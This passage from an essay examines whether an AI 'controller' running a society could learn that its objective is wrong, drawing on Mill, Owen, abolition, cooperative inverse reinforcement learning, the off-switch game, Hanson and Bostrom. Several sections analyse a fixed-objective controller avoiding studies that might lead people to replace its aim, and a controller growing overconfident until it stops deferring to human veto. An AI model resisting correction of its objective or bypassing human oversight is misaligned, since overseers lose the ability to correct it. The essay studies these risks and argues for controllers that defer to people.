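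Mill had been the subject of such an experiment himself. His father raised him on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. At 20, as Mill recalled in his *Autobiography* (1873), he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realized he would not, and for months he felt he had nothing to live for. According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, the crisis came when Mill saw that nobody could live by Bentham's view. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he came to think that cultivating one's character and feelings is essential to a good life.

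The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, explains how an experience like this can count against a person's values. She treats Mill's life as a valid test of a conception of the good, an idea of what makes a life go well. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes Anderson's standard. The conception must give people a way of understanding themselves that they find compelling, and it must explain and resolve their predicament, including why the crisis came and why it ended.

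Bentham's theory failed this test for Mill. If pleasures differ only in amount, it is hard to see why Mill felt empty as a young man with a promising career in reform, or why poetry helped him more than an equally pleasant game would have. His later view, that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, could explain both.

Mill's life alone is weak evidence against Bentham's theory. He might have been exhausted, since his father had started him on Greek at the age of three, and someone with a different temperament might have lived by the theory happily. But if thousands of people grew up with an ideal, found that they couldn't live by it and recovered after giving it up, that would be a good reason to doubt the ideal. A trial that measured only Mill's output might have missed the problem, because he carried on with his usual work out of habit.

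A controller may be unable to have this kind of experience. Mill could discover his mistake because he had needs that his theory left out. A controller with no needs apart from its objective could raise exam scores for a thousand years without having a crisis. The people it governed could have crises, but it would treat those crises as a reason to change course only if it already gave some weight to how people judge their own lives.

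### Who takes part in the experiment

Robert Owen ran an experiment closer to what a controller might attempt. In the early nineteenth century he managed New Lanark, a Scottish mill village, where he controlled the workers' housing, their children's education and many of the rules they lived by. According to Schliesser, Owen presented the village as a test of his principles, which were broadly Bentham's, and concluded that they applied to "all times, persons, and circumstances." He proposed extending them to the whole nation from the top down.

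Owen did learn something important about means, because he found that workers with better housing and schooling were far more productive, and the village made him a lot of money. But he also taught the villagers his principles from early childhood, so their agreement as adults would have been poor evidence that the principles were right. Mill's case shows that such teaching doesn't always work, though it took a severe crisis to undo his.

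Philosophers face a similar difficulty when they say a society has made moral progress, because they seem to be judging the new values by those same values. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process of change instead. If people changed their norms by learning, for example by reducing their biases or living under new arrangements, this is some reason to think the new norms are better.

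*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) applies the idea to the end of slavery. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labor after abolition, and the freed people fought over the terms. They ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them, and the dispute partly corrected racist beliefs about them. Anderson argues that an experiment is more likely to correct moral bias when everyone it affects can help design it and interpret the results.

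Whether an experiment looks like a success can depend on who chooses the measure, as emancipation in Jamaica shows. Many British politicians judged it by its effect on sugar production, which fell by about half after slavery ended there in the 1830s. By that measure, the experiment had failed. But production fell partly because many freed people had left the plantations to farm their own land, which was a large part of what they wanted freedom for.

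A controller could let people choose what a trial measures, publish their interpretations next to its own and change the measure when they objected. This might correct many of its mistakes. But the freed people could refuse to work as well as give their opinions, and the plantations needed workers. If a controller ran the economy with machines, people would have much less to bargain with.

### What would count as an error?

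Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for an aim to be wrong. Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. If they are right, a controller devoted to exam scores is making a factual mistake, even if everyone it governs comes to agree with it. Experiments could reveal the mistake only if people's experiences and considered judgments are evidence of what is good. This evidence would be imperfect, since whole societies have accepted slavery for centuries.

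If there are no moral facts, a controller that aims for high exam scores and achieves them isn't mistaken about anything. But its aim could still be wrong in the sense that it differs from what its builders meant to give it, or from what the people it governs would want if they knew the facts and had tried the alternatives. Experiments can provide good evidence of this kind of error. For example, they can help show whether parents who have seen both kinds of school would give up 3 points of exam scores for happier children.

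The answer might not change what the controller does in either case. Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a controller might understand that people hate its schools, or even that the schools are morally wrong, and keep running them the same way. Someone who thinks that understanding a moral truth always gives a mind some motive to act on it will be more hopeful, but it would be risky to give a machine permanent power based on that theory.

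### A controller that doubts its objective

A controller with a fixed objective also has a reason to avoid finding out that people reject it. Suppose a controller that maximizes exam scores is considering a study of what makes childhood good, and estimates a 20% chance that the study will lead people to replace its objective. If the replacement would lower exam scores by 100 units, that risk lowers the expected scores by 20 units. It may be better to build a controller that is unsure of its objective and has to learn it from people.

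Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They described a game in which a person and a robot get the same reward, defined by what the person values, but only the person knows at first what that is. The robot has to infer it from the person's behavior, and the person has a reason to teach the robot. The robot therefore benefits from learning that it has misunderstood the goal.

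In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), they showed why such a machine might let people stop it. Suppose a controller plans to close all small village schools. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this will make people better off by 10 and a 30% chance that it will make them worse off by 20. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected gain is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If the controller lets people veto the plan, and they know whether the plan would do harm, they will stop it whenever it would. The expected gain is then 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the controller does better by its own estimate if it asks.

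Asking helps less if people make mistakes. Suppose they make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than going ahead as long as people are wrong less than about 46% of the time. But if the controller is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. It will then ask only if it thinks people are wrong less than about 2% of the time, and if it has no doubts, it gains nothing by asking.

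The controller's willingness to defer depends on how confident it is, and it can become confident for bad reasons. Suppose it considers only two things that parents might want from schools, high exam scores and high future earnings, when they mostly want their children to be curious and have friends. Twenty families in a row pick a friendly school with poor results. The controller estimates that parents who wanted high scores would make this choice by mistake 5% of the time, and parents who wanted high earnings 10% of the time. Each family's choice therefore doubles the odds in favor of earnings. If the odds start even, they reach about a million to one (2²⁰) after 20 choices. The controller is now almost certain of an aim that parents don't have, and it sees little reason to ask them.

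A more careful controller would notice that both theories fit badly. Even if parents wanted high earnings, 20 such choices in a row would have a probability of one in 10²⁰. The controller could set aside some probability for aims it hadn't thought of, and treat a surprise this large as a reason to stop and ask. Good statisticians check their models this way, and an AI could do it constantly.

But the controller could also explain the surprise by deciding that parents often make mistakes when choosing schools. Their choice of the friendly school would then no longer be evidence of what they want. The same behaviour can come from wanting one thing and choosing badly or from wanting another and choosing well. Talking to parents helps to distinguish these cases, but people sometimes describe their own wishes wrongly, and a controller that already thinks parents are confused may discount what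 they say.

A controller could also change the wishes it is supposed to learn. If it taught every child, it would help form their aims, as Owen did at New Lanark, and would eventually be learning its own aims from the adults they became. Its builders could tell it to count only the wishes people would have had without its influence. After a few generations, though, nobody would have grown up without that influence, so the controller would have to estimate those wishes with its own model.

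Uncertainty is still better than a fixed objective. A controller that started with a wide range of possible aims, and stayed unsure for long enough, could correct many errors that a fixed objective would make permanent. It would fail if the true aim lay outside that range or if it misread people's behavior, and in either case it might not see a need to ask for help.

### Trying out different aims

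The controller could explore values as well as policies. It could have several evaluators, each with a different standard for a good society, and let each govern some regions. It could then score each evaluator's regions by every evaluator's standard. The results might look like this.

| What the regions aim for | Exam scores | Happiness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam scores | 9 | 4 | 3 |
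| Happiness | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Independence | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Each evaluator rates its own regions highest. If the controller weights the three standards equally, the happiness and independence regions tie at 19 points and the exam-score regions get 16. If it counts exam scores double, the exam-score regions move from last to first with 25 points, ahead of happiness with 24 and independence with 23. The experiment produces all nine numbers in the table but not the weights.

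The controller would still learn a lot from this kind of experiment. If the regions that aimed for independence also had the best exam scores, even the evaluator that judged regions only by exams would recommend copying them. The controller could also ask people who had lived in two kinds of region which they preferred. Mill argued similarly in *Utilitarianism* that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. Such judges are never entirely neutral, because where people grow up affects what they can enjoy elsewhere, but they know more than someone who has only read the statistics.

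If the controller combines the evaluators' verdicts by a rule of its own, that rule is a higher-level fixed aim that the evaluators can't correct. If the evaluators keep authority over their regions even when the controller disagrees, the arrangement begins to resemble a decentralized system. Regions that have followed different values for a century may also refuse to merge again when the controller wants to combine what they have learned. As with independent judges, the controller would have to give up some control to learn the most.

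### Does selection favor good values?

Rival governments might correct bad values even if no one recognizes them as bad. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that cultures used to work this way. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted customs that made it hard to survive, its neighbors soon replaced it.

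Hanson thinks this process has nearly stopped. Most of the old cultures have merged into national ones, and the world's elites increasingly share a single culture. Cultures rarely die now because of prosperity and peace, yet activists change norms faster than before, mostly for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, and suspects that it explains falling birth rates and perhaps overspending on medicine and education. But individuals can still easily vary technology and business practices, and innovation in those areas is still fast.

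Copying adds to the problem. In *Pay Pariah Cults?*, Hanson points out that a culture often becomes better adapted by moving toward the world average. But when many cultures do this, they become more alike, and selection has less variety to act on.

Companies offer some evidence that a single authority can struggle to repair its own culture. According to *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, about two-thirds of big efforts to change a company's culture fail, even though chief executives have great power and strong incentives to succeed. Company cultures stay good on average because new companies with good cultures keep replacing old ones. An AI controller might be much better than a chief executive at changing its culture, but if it failed, it would have no competitor to replace it.

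Still, Hanson would rather replace accidental selection with deliberate steering than bring back the world of 1700. That would require better knowledge of how cultures change, more competent government and values that give more weight to adaptation. In *Directed Culture Trials*, an October 2026 post in *Overcoming Bias*, he warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation." A controller could be well placed to provide one. But in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson also suggests that weak government may have been a major reason for past competition. Competent government aimed at the wrong goals would make a society worse adapted, and do so faster.

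Even if Hanson is right about history, selection rewards whatever helps a culture survive and grow. He expects small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, to dominate the world within a few centuries if they keep doubling every 20 years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would number 8 billion in a little under 290 years. This would prove that large families and separation from outsiders help a community to spread, but not that the Amish are right to end most children's schooling at about 14.

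Hanson replies that a way of life that dies out can't achieve anything else, so people who care about the distant future should want their descendants to be well adapted. This is a good reason to treat survival as a requirement but not as the goal, since many societies could survive and some would be much better to live in than others.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom had already described how the beings that survive competition might have little of what we value. Free competition among advanced minds could favor beings that work all the time, have no use for play, art or friendship, and might not even be conscious. If competition lasts, small differences are enough to decide which way of life dominates. Suppose two societies start out the same size, but one grows by 2.5% a year while the other spends more on leisure and grows by 2%. After 500 years, the second society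 has only about 8% of their combined wealth, even if nobody has attacked it.

Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits evolution selects for. A singleton could do this, for example by taxing the fast-growing society to protect the other one. On this view, good values might last only in a world without rivals.

The two arguments weaken each other's conclusions. If Bostrom is right, Hanson can't assume that more competition would bring better values. But Bostrom's remedy works only if whoever coordinates the policy already knows which values to protect, and a controller devoted to exam scores would protect the wrong ones. Selection would at least remove some disastrous values, including those that led a society to starve itself, even if no one in charge understood the mistake.

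### What neighbors provide

Competition between governments tests whether each can survive, shows what pursuing other aims looks like in practice, and gives people a place from which to object. A controller could replace some of these functions more easily than others.

A controller can test its regions by letting some of them fail, but it cannot test itself this way. Losing this test would be serious if the controller's aims led to collapse, because no other society would be left to recover first. The loss may be small for less extreme errors. Survival is weak evidence of whether children are lonely, and governments today can last a long time with bad aims.

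In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Opponents elsewhere had predicted that voting would ruin family life, and campaigners could point to a country where it hadn't. A controller that gave no weight to what women wanted would have had no reason to run that trial, but it could still have learned from the example if it had left some communities free to pursue aims it considered mistaken.

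Critics outside the controller's rule are the hardest to replace. Even if a controller published everything its own critics wrote, those critics would still depend on it for their safety and might have learned most of what they knew from its schools.

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland and published an account of his life in 1845. The book made him easier to find, and American law still allowed his owner to have him captured, so he left for Ireland and Britain. He spent nearly two years there speaking against American slavery, until his supporters bought his freedom.

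Competition between governments had protected people like Douglass poorly. European empires had competed for centuries to profit from slavery, and a single controller with better aims could have abolished it everywhere at once. But if that controller had shared the slaveholders' aims, Douglass would have had nowhere to escape to.
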